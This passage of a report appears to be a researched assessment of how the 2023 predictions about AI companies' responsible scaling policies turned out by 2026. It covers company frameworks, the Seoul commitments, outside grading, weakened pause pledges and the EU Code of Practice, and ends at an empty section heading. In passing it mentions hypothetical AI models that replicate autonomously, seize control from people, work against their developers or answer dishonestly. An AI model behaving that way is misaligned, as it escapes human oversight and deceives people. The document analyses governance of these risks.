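# How the 2023 predictions for responsible scaling policies turned out

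## The 2023 predictions and how to score them

A responsible scaling policy is a published document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) company commits to strengthening its safeguards as its models become more dangerous. The company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and the protections it must have before it builds or releases such a model. If the protections are not ready, the company has to wait. "Scaling" means making AI systems more capable, through more computing power or better methods. The idea for these policies came from ARC Evals, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It became an independent non-profit in December 2023 and is now called METR. Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, put the first such policy into effect on 19 September 2023.

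That autumn, the people who had designed and promoted these policies predicted that other companies would adopt their own, that governments would base laws on them, and that developers would stop when their safeguards fell behind. They firmly expected some of this, hoped for some of it, and made some of it conditional on events that might never happen. As of December 2026, the predictions can be checked against company policies, statutes and release decisions.

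Companies give these documents different names. "Scaling policy" is the general term, and "RSP" is short for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, though writers in 2023 used "RSP" for all such policies. The predictions mostly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

### What a scaling policy contains

The standard description is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which the group posted on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. A developer with such a policy states how capable a model it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or scaling until those protections improve. METR wanted a good policy to have five components:

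- Limits: the specific observations about dangerous capabilities that would show further scaling to be unsafe, or quite possibly unsafe. A level of capability fixed in this way is a capability threshold.
- Protections: the safeguards that the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risk.
- Evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs in time.
- Response: what the developer does if a model passes the limits and the protections cannot catch up quickly. METR looked here for a readiness to pause further gains in capability and to treat any dangerous model with caution.
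- Accountability: the arrangements that let outsiders check whether the developer keeps its commitments, criticise the policy, and see that nobody changes it in haste or in secret.

The response is the component most likely to lose a company money and market position, so it is the first thing to look for when comparing policies.

METR's worked example is about biological weapons. METR reasoned that someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous one already, and that a future language model might spread that expertise by guiding a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols in detail. If a model can do this, its developer must prevent anyone inside or outside the company from using it to get that help. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft, because anyone who has the weights can get around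 the restrictions.

A developer that cannot prevent the misuse must not deploy the model, even internally. This is a release hold, in which the developer withholds a finished model but may continue training. A developer that cannot protect the weights must secure them as well as it can and build no more models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. This is a training pause, in which the developer stops building more capable models. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls such promises if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place before work continues.

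Anthropic's first policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards matched to levels of capability and loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at ASL-2. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic promised that before training such a model, it would have security good enough that terrorists and criminal hackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. It would deploy the model only after leading experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

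The timing of the tests mattered as much as their content, since a company that tests too rarely can train past a threshold without noticing. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, and at least every three months. It intended the tests to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model was expected to become dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore increase its effective compute fourfold before the next and still be at only two-thirds of the dangerous level.

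If a test raised an alarm before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the model was close to the next level, the company would not resume training until it had defined that level and met the level's security requirements. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. But if Anthropic concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. Anthropic would therefore decide whether an alarm was false, although it stood to lose from a real one. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

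### From the pause letter to the UK summit

The policies appeared during a debate over whether to stop AI development altogether. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. METR presented scaling policies as something that both supporters of a moratorium and people who thought it premature to worry could accept, because a company would stop only if tests found real danger. On 27 October, at the British government's request, six companies published accounts of their safety practices. The same day, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine recommended processes. This process included preparing for a pause, but the document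 stated that none of its contents were mandatory policy. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, Anthropic's chief executive told governments that such policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*). He hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies and countries would build on one another's ideas.

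### Four texts and their authors' interests

METR worded its own forecast modestly, calling it "realistic to hope" for three developments in sequence. Within a few months, more than one developer would have adopted a reasonably strong first policy. Outside parties would then compare, criticise and stress-test the policies, while developers learned from running tests and improving their safeguards. Later, several developers would have strong policies proven in practice, and those practices and the people who had carried them out would be a valuable resource for regulators. METR did not expect regulators simply to copy the companies, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

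METR was not a neutral observer, because it had advised Anthropic on its policy and specialised in the kind of testing on which every scaling policy depends. In September, it called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe, in a text that survives on a discussion forum as *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*. Readers worried that this would sound like an alternative to regulation, so on 26 October, a month after making the proposal, METR dropped the phrase and added its plainest warning about the proposal's limits, saying that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. The edit did not reverse METR's position, since it had already anticipated audits and regulation in the September text.

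The same text has an escape clause, a provision that lets a company relax its commitments if competitors go ahead without similar safeguards. METR saw that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed forward, which could leave the world worse off. So it suggested that a developer might in some circumstances keep scaling past its own limits. The developer would have to believe the risk from others' scaling was unacceptably high, and to have exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits for every developer, itself included.

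Anthropic's first policy had a narrower version. The company could "envisage a substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and Anthropic rejected in a footnote the argument that a dangerous model becomes acceptable because other companies have dangerous models too.

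The most ambitious account, *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023), came in October from Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who disclosed that he had helped draft the company's policy. In his account, companies promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain capabilities and to resume only when they meet safety targets. Governments see the system working and use it as the basis for "hard regulation". By the time models might be able to seize control from people, researchers can tell what a model would try to do by examining its inner workings, and governments make that examination compulsory. A developer that fails it cannot continue scaling until the science improves, which forces it to move resources from scaling into safety research.

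Hubinger gave several reasons for starting with companies. He argued that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80 per cent of the players have accepted a standard and the rest are going ahead without it. He also thought that companies would commit more readily because the strictest conditions applied only to future models. But a company that committed for that reason may want to renegotiate once those conditions start to affect it. Hubinger called the chain one story of success and did not say that he expected it to happen by default. He worried that the effort could fail at any step.

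Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) contains the most direct prediction about law. He expected company policies to make effective regulation more likely, because they would show lawmakers what was feasible, build momentum and make serious precautions seem legitimate. If he had thought that they would make regulation harder, he would have had "significant reservations". He did not regard the policies as a substitute for law, because not every company would adopt one, oversight would be weak, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where ARC Evals began, and METR credited him with much of the design of scaling policies, so he was assessing his own idea. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* also names him as one of the trust's five initial trustees. The trust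 elects some of Anthropic's directors, and the board consults it before changing the RSP. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but Christiano's post does not mention his role.

Christiano also estimated that a very good policy, well implemented, might cut the risk from AI tenfold. When readers doubted this, he explained in the comments that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development". His estimate therefore doesn't show how much voluntary policies alone should have achieved.

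Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had spent months helping to get scaling policies adopted. He opened his 27 October essay, *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest through her in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He would have preferred a global pause backed by regulation, but he valued scaling policies because people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree that certain findings would justify stopping. He expected that wider agreement to make good regulation easier to achieve.

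Karnofsky saw the main danger in the plan as governments taking company policies to be enough, and either not regulating or writing the policies into law unchanged. He judged this danger fairly low. He expected lawmakers to treat company practice as a minimum if there was strong support for rules well beyond what companies want. Without that support, he thought strict rules would not pass anyway, and industry standards that include conditional pauses would be a major gain over having none. He added that regulation would be necessary and "should almost certainly end up stricter" than what companies impose on themselves.

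### Six tests

Six predictions from the four texts can be checked against later events. Company practice is a floor if the law goes beyond it and a ceiling if the law stops there. Crowding out means that voluntary action makes stronger public rules less likely.

| Test | Success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | By about March 2024 a second developer has a policy with all five components, and most frontier developers follow | Most frontier developers adopt policies, but late or without a component such as the readiness to pause | Few developers besides Anthropic tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities |
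| Improvement | Outsiders compare and criticise the policies, and new versions at several developers become more specific and more binding | Criticism and experience accumulate, but new versions gain in some components and lose in others | Policies stay vague, or their central commitments weaken |
| Passage into law | A binding law builds on company policies and itself ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards | A transparency law makes developers publish and follow a safety framework but leaves its content largely to them | No binding law takes up the idea |
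| Law stricter than company policy | The law requires safeguards, or a halt, beyond what the leading developers have promised | The law adds reporting, audits or penalties, or holds weaker companies to the leaders' practice | The law stops at company practice or below it |
| Pauses | A developer whose safeguards lag behind a threshold stops training more capable models until they catch up | The developer holds back a release for that reason while training may continue | The developer goes ahead, or rewrites its policy so that the duty to stop disappears |
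| No crowding out | Lawmakers build on company policies, and no stronger rule falls because of them | Opponents of a rule cite company policies, with unclear effect | A government drops or weakens a rule because companies already have policies |

The spread of scaling policies has the clearest starting point. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues rapidly reviewed the six companies' publications of 27 October 2023 and found that only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. Google DeepMind was still preparing one, OpenAI had announced one without publishing it, and Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's. METR's timetable of "a few months" from September was a hope, and it runs to about March 2024. METR's phrase "reasonably strong" is vague, and its five components are the fairest way to define it. For the wider spread across the industry, Hubinger's 80 per cent would have meant five of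 those six companies.

Another hope was that the policies would improve, and judging this requires a standard from outside the companies. One such standard, from the UK Government's paper, is that observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Others come from Christiano's list of what Anthropic's policy lacked. He wanted tests more clearly related to actual risk, proper audits of security, independent oversight of changes to the policy, and a fuller account of ASL-4, the level above ASL-3. One reader of his post proposed a simpler check. If the policies were still vague after a year, that would suggest "safety-washing", or appearing cautious without being so. A longer policy would not necessarily do better on any of these measures.

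The authors differed in how firmly they predicted passage into law. Christiano expected only that effective regulation would become more likely, which one country's failure to legislate cannot refute. Hubinger described binding law as a step toward success. Neither METR nor Amodei wanted governments to copy company documents word for word, so a law can succeed on this test without using the companies' wording. It must, however, require companies to tie safeguards to capabilities. A law that only makes a company publish whatever link it chooses counts as only a partial success, because the company can still set a low standard.

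Karnofsky's prediction about stricter law becomes unfalsifiable if political support is inferred from the law that passes. A strict law would then show that support was strong and company practice was a floor, and a weak law would show only that support was weak, so neither could count against the prediction. Political support should therefore be judged by something other than the final statute, such as votes in a legislature on a stronger bill that later failed. If support was weak, his argument still implies that company policies contain conditional pauses worth having, which can be checked. The law should also be compared with the company policies in force when lawmakers settled it, because a company could make an unchanged law look strict by weakening its own commitments afterwards.

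METR expected development to halt where dangerous capabilities appeared, but only if tests were accurate enough to find them and the developer's protections were not ready. If every developer's safeguards were ready in time, the absence of pauses would leave the prediction untested. Holding back a release gets only partial credit, even though it can satisfy the wording of a policy such as Anthropic's, which promised in 2023 to pause scaling "and/or delay the deployment of new models". A hold keeps a dangerous model from customers but does not stop the company from building the next one, and Hubinger's argument that a block would push resources into safety research depends on development stopping. A delay for commercial reasons gets no credit. If a developer openly invoked an escape clause on METR's terms, it would have followed METR's design, but the predicted pause would still not have happened.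 Since a hold can end and a pause can begin within weeks, any verdict has to specify the company, what it stopped and the date.

Crowding out is the hardest of the six to score, because nobody can observe the laws that governments would have passed if no company had written a policy. The 2023 dispute was mainly about whether political attention is limited, so that a weak measure uses up the chance for a strong one. Some of Christiano's readers feared that companies would use their policies to shape the law in their own favour, and that the public would hear "responsible scaling" as an assurance that all was well. Hubinger held that influence grows with use and that early wins make later ones easier. Christiano had limited confidence in his view, since he was no expert on policy and was relying partly on the impressions of people who knew more. The best evidence, though it may not settle the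 question, is the record of particular bills, including who cited company policies, whether they supported or opposed the bill, and what lawmakers changed afterwards.

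## The Seoul commitments and the spread of company policies

Anthropic had the only scaling policy for about three months. OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which METR first issued in August 2024 and has since updated, originally compared these three policies. Each company had set capability thresholds, promised tighter security and limits on deployment for models that approached those thresholds, and given conditions for halting deployment and development. On accountability, the companies mostly stated an intention to explore oversight by boards or outside parties. If that intention counts as accountability, OpenAI's policy had all five components METR had asked for, and METR's hope for a second reasonably strong policy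 came true within three months.

### The promise made at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu AI (China). Signatories without a safety framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

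The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI governance documents. Each company had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain with examples how it had chosen them. It had to describe how it would find and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased model weights, and what it would do when a model reached a threshold. It could keep developing and deploying the model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation could achieve that, it committed, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Other clauses covered internal governance, public reporting and any role for outsiders.

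Most of the signatories had never made an if-then commitment of this kind. The commitment was stricter than Anthropic's first policy in one respect. It had no escape clause, so a company that could not keep the risk below its threshold had to stop, regardless of what its competitors were doing.

The promise was loose in other ways. Each company chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and could define them by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. A company could therefore make a threshold depend on its competitors' behaviour and still comply with the wording. Companies could also change their approach as the science developed, if they published their reasons. The text named nobody to judge compliance and set no penalty.

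Governments also agreed at Seoul to set thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries would develop shared thresholds for severe risk. Until they did, each company would set its own. Zhipu AI made its promise without its government doing the same, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that China did not sign the summit's declaration.

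### Who published

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies that had published a framework by September 2024. The fourth was Magic, a start-up building coding models, which had not been among the sixteen companies at Seoul. By December 2025 METR listed twelve, adding Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Most of these eight published in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft by then and finished its policy in August, six months after the deadline.

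Magic, NVIDIA and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI had meanwhile joined the list of signatories, bringing the total to twenty. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the update to the list to 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

Sources disagree on how many signatories failed to publish the framework they had promised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, named six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight out of twenty, the other two being IBM and Samsung. According to METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had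 published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Eight is the better figure, because IBM's summary is not a framework for severe risks and Samsung's document covers a narrower subject than the one it had promised to address.

In early 2026 Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, counted eleven companies that had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic. Including Anthropic brings the total to twelve, which matches METR's count.

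Twelve is a generous count, because some of these documents are scaling policies only in name. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them. Those from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had none, so they did not specify when stronger safeguards would become necessary. Cohere's framework deals mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. The company left out AI systems that act or copy themselves autonomously because it considered research into such risks immature. By METR's own lenient reading, only seven companies had something under all five of its original headings: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

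The largest gap is in China. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by November 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models are among the most widely used in the world, had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found no framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, by then called Z.ai. Chinese developers are bound by national rules, and the institute briefed its reviewers on those rules so that they would not assume a company without a framework had no obligations. But one reviewer described leaving the gravest risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". Outside China, Mistral had also signed at Seoul but still had no framework two years later.

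The share of companies with a policy therefore depends on which companies one counts. All six companies that described their safety practices to the British government in October 2023 had a policy by early 2025, more than the 80 per cent Hubinger had in mind. Of the twenty Seoul signatories, 60 per cent had one. So did five of the nine companies in the institute's 2026 index, which were selected mainly for the capability of their models. The prediction is easiest to meet with the six companies from 2023, because the British government chose them partly for their existing willingness to talk about safety. The index best represents the frontier in 2026, although it leaves out Microsoft and Amazon.

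### What outside reviewers found

METR had also hoped that outsiders would compare and criticise the policies, and they did. METR's own comparison records which elements appear in each document and quotes the relevant passages without grading them. It is useful for checking what a company has written, but METR invented the policy format and is generous about what counts as including an element. For example, it credits NVIDIA with conditions for halting development because NVIDIA's policy mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", although the policy does not specify when that would be.

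Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI were much stricter. They scored the twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the scoring and two others checked it for consistency. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI (33), G42 (24), Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft and Amazon (18 each), and xAI and NVIDIA (16 each). Magic, Naver and Cohere scored lowest, with between 8 and 11 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

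The scores are low partly because of the standard, which the researchers called aspirational, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. But they calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best clause that any of the twelve had already published on each criterion. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five they considered the leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The researchers suggested that companies outside this group might find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

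The main requirement of the Seoul text was to set thresholds for intolerable risk that others could check, but every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count. No company committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and seven of the twelve had nothing on internal audit. The researchers concluded that the policies worked better as tools for a company's own learning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

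The study's authors acknowledge its limits. They scored only the companies' documents, so a company could score well without keeping its promises, or badly despite careful practices if its document was thin. They also checked whether a process existed, not how good it was. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D−, with some credit for having safety teams, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The ranking resembles SaferAI's at the top but does not independently confirm it, because the institute took its indicators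 for this area from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download, since their customers decide which safeguards to build in. That is a reasonable objection to a grade for safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in 2024.

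### What companies say they will do if safeguards are not ready

The table shows what four developers other than Anthropic say they will do if a model is dangerous and the protections are not ready. This bears more directly on whether a policy could ever stop a company than reviewers' grades do, because the grades combine many things. The statements come from the policy versions that METR quoted in December 2025, and the last column draws on the readings of Stelling and colleagues and the institute's reviewers.

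| Company | Before release | Before further development | Allowance for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Pauses deployment until mitigations catch up | Pauses development until mitigations catch up | None reported |
| OpenAI | Does not deploy a model at the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk | At the "Critical" threshold, halts until it has specified adequate safeguards and security | May adjust its requirements in light of competitors' behaviour |
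| Meta | Does not release a model at the "high" threshold | At the "critical" threshold, stops if it cannot mitigate the risk | The critical threshold applies only if the model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe |
| Google DeepMind | Deploys if it judges the risk acceptable | Continues if it judges the risk acceptable | May weigh the extra risk relative to competitors' models |

Microsoft gives the plainest answer. If it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until its methods improve. It ties this commitment to a four-level scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium under its ordinary rules, but a model rated high or critical needs further review and mitigation. The report describes if-then commitments as a key part of these frameworks.

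OpenAI sets different thresholds for withholding a model from release and for halting its development. A model at the High threshold could significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI can keep developing such a model with suitable security but does not deploy it until the safeguards are good enough. It promises to halt development only at the Critical threshold, where a model could create a new kind of danger. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains, so the promise to halt is weaker than it looks in the table. The board can reverse that decision.

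Meta's wording is firm, but its threshold is hard to reach. The company stops development only if a model would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out one of its catastrophe scenarios. If a rival's model already gave the same help, Meta arguably would not have to stop. Meta would also first pause to investigate whether other obstacles would prevent the scenario from leading to a real catastrophe. If it found some, it would add new scenarios to its framework and assess the model again.

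Google DeepMind's text contains no statement as strong as Microsoft's. It gives examples of when the company will consider the risk acceptable for "further development or deployment", such as when security matches or exceeds what the company applies to other models with similar capabilities or risks. METR counted this passage as a condition for halting development, presumably because a model that failed the test could not proceed. The institute's reviewers, however, judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of the text.

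Three other companies made promises only about release. Naver wrote that it should deploy AI systems only if their safeguards had proven effective. Amazon promised not to deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards but gave no condition for halting development. xAI said it would deploy a system that answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry and had a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK. These thresholds are easier to check than most of the policies, but a system that lied almost half the time on MASK would still meet the honesty threshold. The institute's reviewers also found no procedure connecting a breach to a decision about deployment and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

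### How the texts changed

After the first round of policies, several companies added allowances for what rivals do. Anthropic's first version had allowed looser safeguards only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund recount that, starting with the second version, which METR dates to October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Google DeepMind added its allowance in the third version of its framework. One of the institute's reviewers traced OpenAI's allowance to an update of the Preparedness Framework. The word "uniquely" in Meta's definition of its threshold has a similar effect.

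There are reasonable arguments for such clauses. A safeguard that one company applies alone may do little good if a rival sells the same capability without it, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. METR itself suggested an escape clause in 2023, but only as a last resort that a company would have to declare openly. With the later clauses, if each company measures its risk against what the others are doing, one company's lower standard becomes the baseline for the rest. Stelling and colleagues warned of this, and the institute's reviewers saw the same weakness in all the developers' frameworks.

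The third version of Google DeepMind's framework covered more dangers than the policy of any of the other eleven companies, including manipulation of people and models that work against their developers, but it also removed precise definitions. Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research no longer gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, and referred only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

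xAI's revision was mostly a retreat. Its February 2025 draft had promised outside testing of safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement in some cases. By August it said only that it "may" notify the authorities, and the promise of outside testing had gone. The draft had also included specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, a model whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds, and a month later the final policy left them out. It released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting test results, although it had undertaken to share such results. The order of events doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. An outsider could not tell, though, because the company gave no clear reason.

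The signatories had agreed at Seoul to give their reasons publicly when they changed their approach. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker passages at either xAI or Google DeepMind, but Anthropic gave a long explanation in February 2026 when it dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Frequent revision can be a sign of learning, but it also means anyone relying on a commitment has to check which version is in force.

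By June 2026 the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. They criticized Anthropic most sharply, and one wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel's leanings matter less for the finding about pledges than for its grades, because anyone can compare successive versions of the policies. The reviewers also found improvements at Meta, which had added detail on how it identifies threats and had begun to cover loss of control over AI systems, and at Anthropic, which had committed to outside reviews of its procedures.

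### Why the policies spread

Anthropic credits its own example for the spread of these policies, writing in its February 2026 review of the RSP that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. OpenAI did, but Google DeepMind took eight months. Williams and Freund also say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and the resemblance between the documents supports this. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the Seoul text drew on the three frameworks that existed at the time.

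Within about five weeks of Anthropic publishing its policy, OpenAI had announced its own and Google DeepMind was preparing one. Some of that work may have begun before Anthropic published. Karnofsky had already been urging companies to adopt such policies, so his advice could explain part of what looks like imitation.

The British government's first request had a limited effect. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists Microsoft, Amazon and Meta among the six companies that responded in October 2023. None of the three had a scaling policy then or published one in the following year. All three published one around the Paris summit, after they had signed a specific promise with a deadline. This is the best evidence that Seoul made a difference, because the same companies, under a similar government, went from general descriptions of their practices to policies with thresholds,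 or at least with conditions on release.

Signing the Seoul pledge did not by itself determine whether a company published a policy. Magic published seven months before the deadline without having signed, and eight of the twenty signatories did not keep the pledge. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published, which is consistent with the pledge having mattered, but companies already inclined to publish would also have been the most likely to sign.

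*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on a related set of safety commitments, which they had made to the US government between July 2023 and July 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored at least 66 per cent. The other ten averaged about 41 per cent, and none scored above 60. Companies that had signed earlier generally did better. The forum publishes technical advice on putting safety frameworks into practice, which may have helped its members. But they are also large or safety-minded companies with staff available for such work, and they are the same six that Britain approached in 2023, so they might have complied without the forum.

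By 2026, the law had become another reason for companies to have a policy. The institute linked that year's fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States. Those deadlines cannot explain the first policies of 2023, but they make the later growth poor evidence that companies voluntarily follow each other's example. Most likely, Anthropic and METR supplied a model to copy, and the summit gave reluctant companies a date by which to copy it. Neither had much effect on companies that governments were not already talking to.

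### Marks for spread and improvement

The spread of company policies was a partial success as of June 2026. The second policy came out on time, and five of the nine companies in the institute's index had one. But xAI's policy was late and had no condition for halting development. Four of the nine companies therefore ever had a policy with all of METR's components, which is less than the majority required for full success.

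Outsiders compared and criticised the policies much as METR had hoped. Through the end of 2025, new versions covered more but were less precise, which amounts to a partial success on improvement. By June 2026 the result was a failure, because four of the five leading developers had weakened their commitment to pause and the fifth, xAI, had never made one. Without that commitment, a company can continue development even after it detects a danger and reports it accurately.

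At the start of 2025, a commenter reviewing *RSPs are pauses done right* wrote that there was no likely path to 80 per cent of companies having a reasonable policy if powerful AI arrived soon. Even Anthropic, the commenter noted, had not yet set out its requirements for ASL-4. Most of the missing Western policies appeared within weeks, so the comment was too pessimistic about whether companies would publish policies, but it has held up better on whether those policies would be reasonable. In December 2025, on METR's lenient count, five of the six companies of 2023 had conditions for halting development, which is just over 80 per cent. Six months later, four of those five had weakened them. The commenter also doubted that the United States would soon put such policies into durable law, and thought that scaling policies deserved to be called pauses done right only if regulation enforced them.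 Hubinger replied that he had already said this in his plan, whose second step was for governments to step in.

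## The EU Code of Practice

The European Union passed a law covering the same dangers before most companies had published a scaling policy. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on the providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the European market through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Article 55 requires these providers to test their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It contains no capability thresholds and no duty to pause.

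The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. It turns Article 55 into ten commitments.

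### How the text came about

The Commission appointed nine independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of this chapter. In a joint statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they called the Code voluntary and their chapter "a way of complying" with the systemic-risk duties, so a company may choose another way to comply.

The first draft of the Code appeared in November 2024, and participants had until the 28th to rate each measure using the questionnaire in COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024). The clearest weakening came with the third draft, on 11 March 2025. According to the legal publisher LexisNexis, that draft replaced prescriptive rules with expectations about results and removed the key performance indicators. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes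 the changes as refinements that kept the Code's objectives. That may be true, but shared indicators would have made it easier to hold every company to the same standard.

The final text was due in May and came out in July, three weeks before the duties took effect. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, noted that companies were then attacking the EU's digital rules as too burdensome. The timing suggests that the complaints may have changed the text, but doesn't show that they did.

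### One model, from training to release

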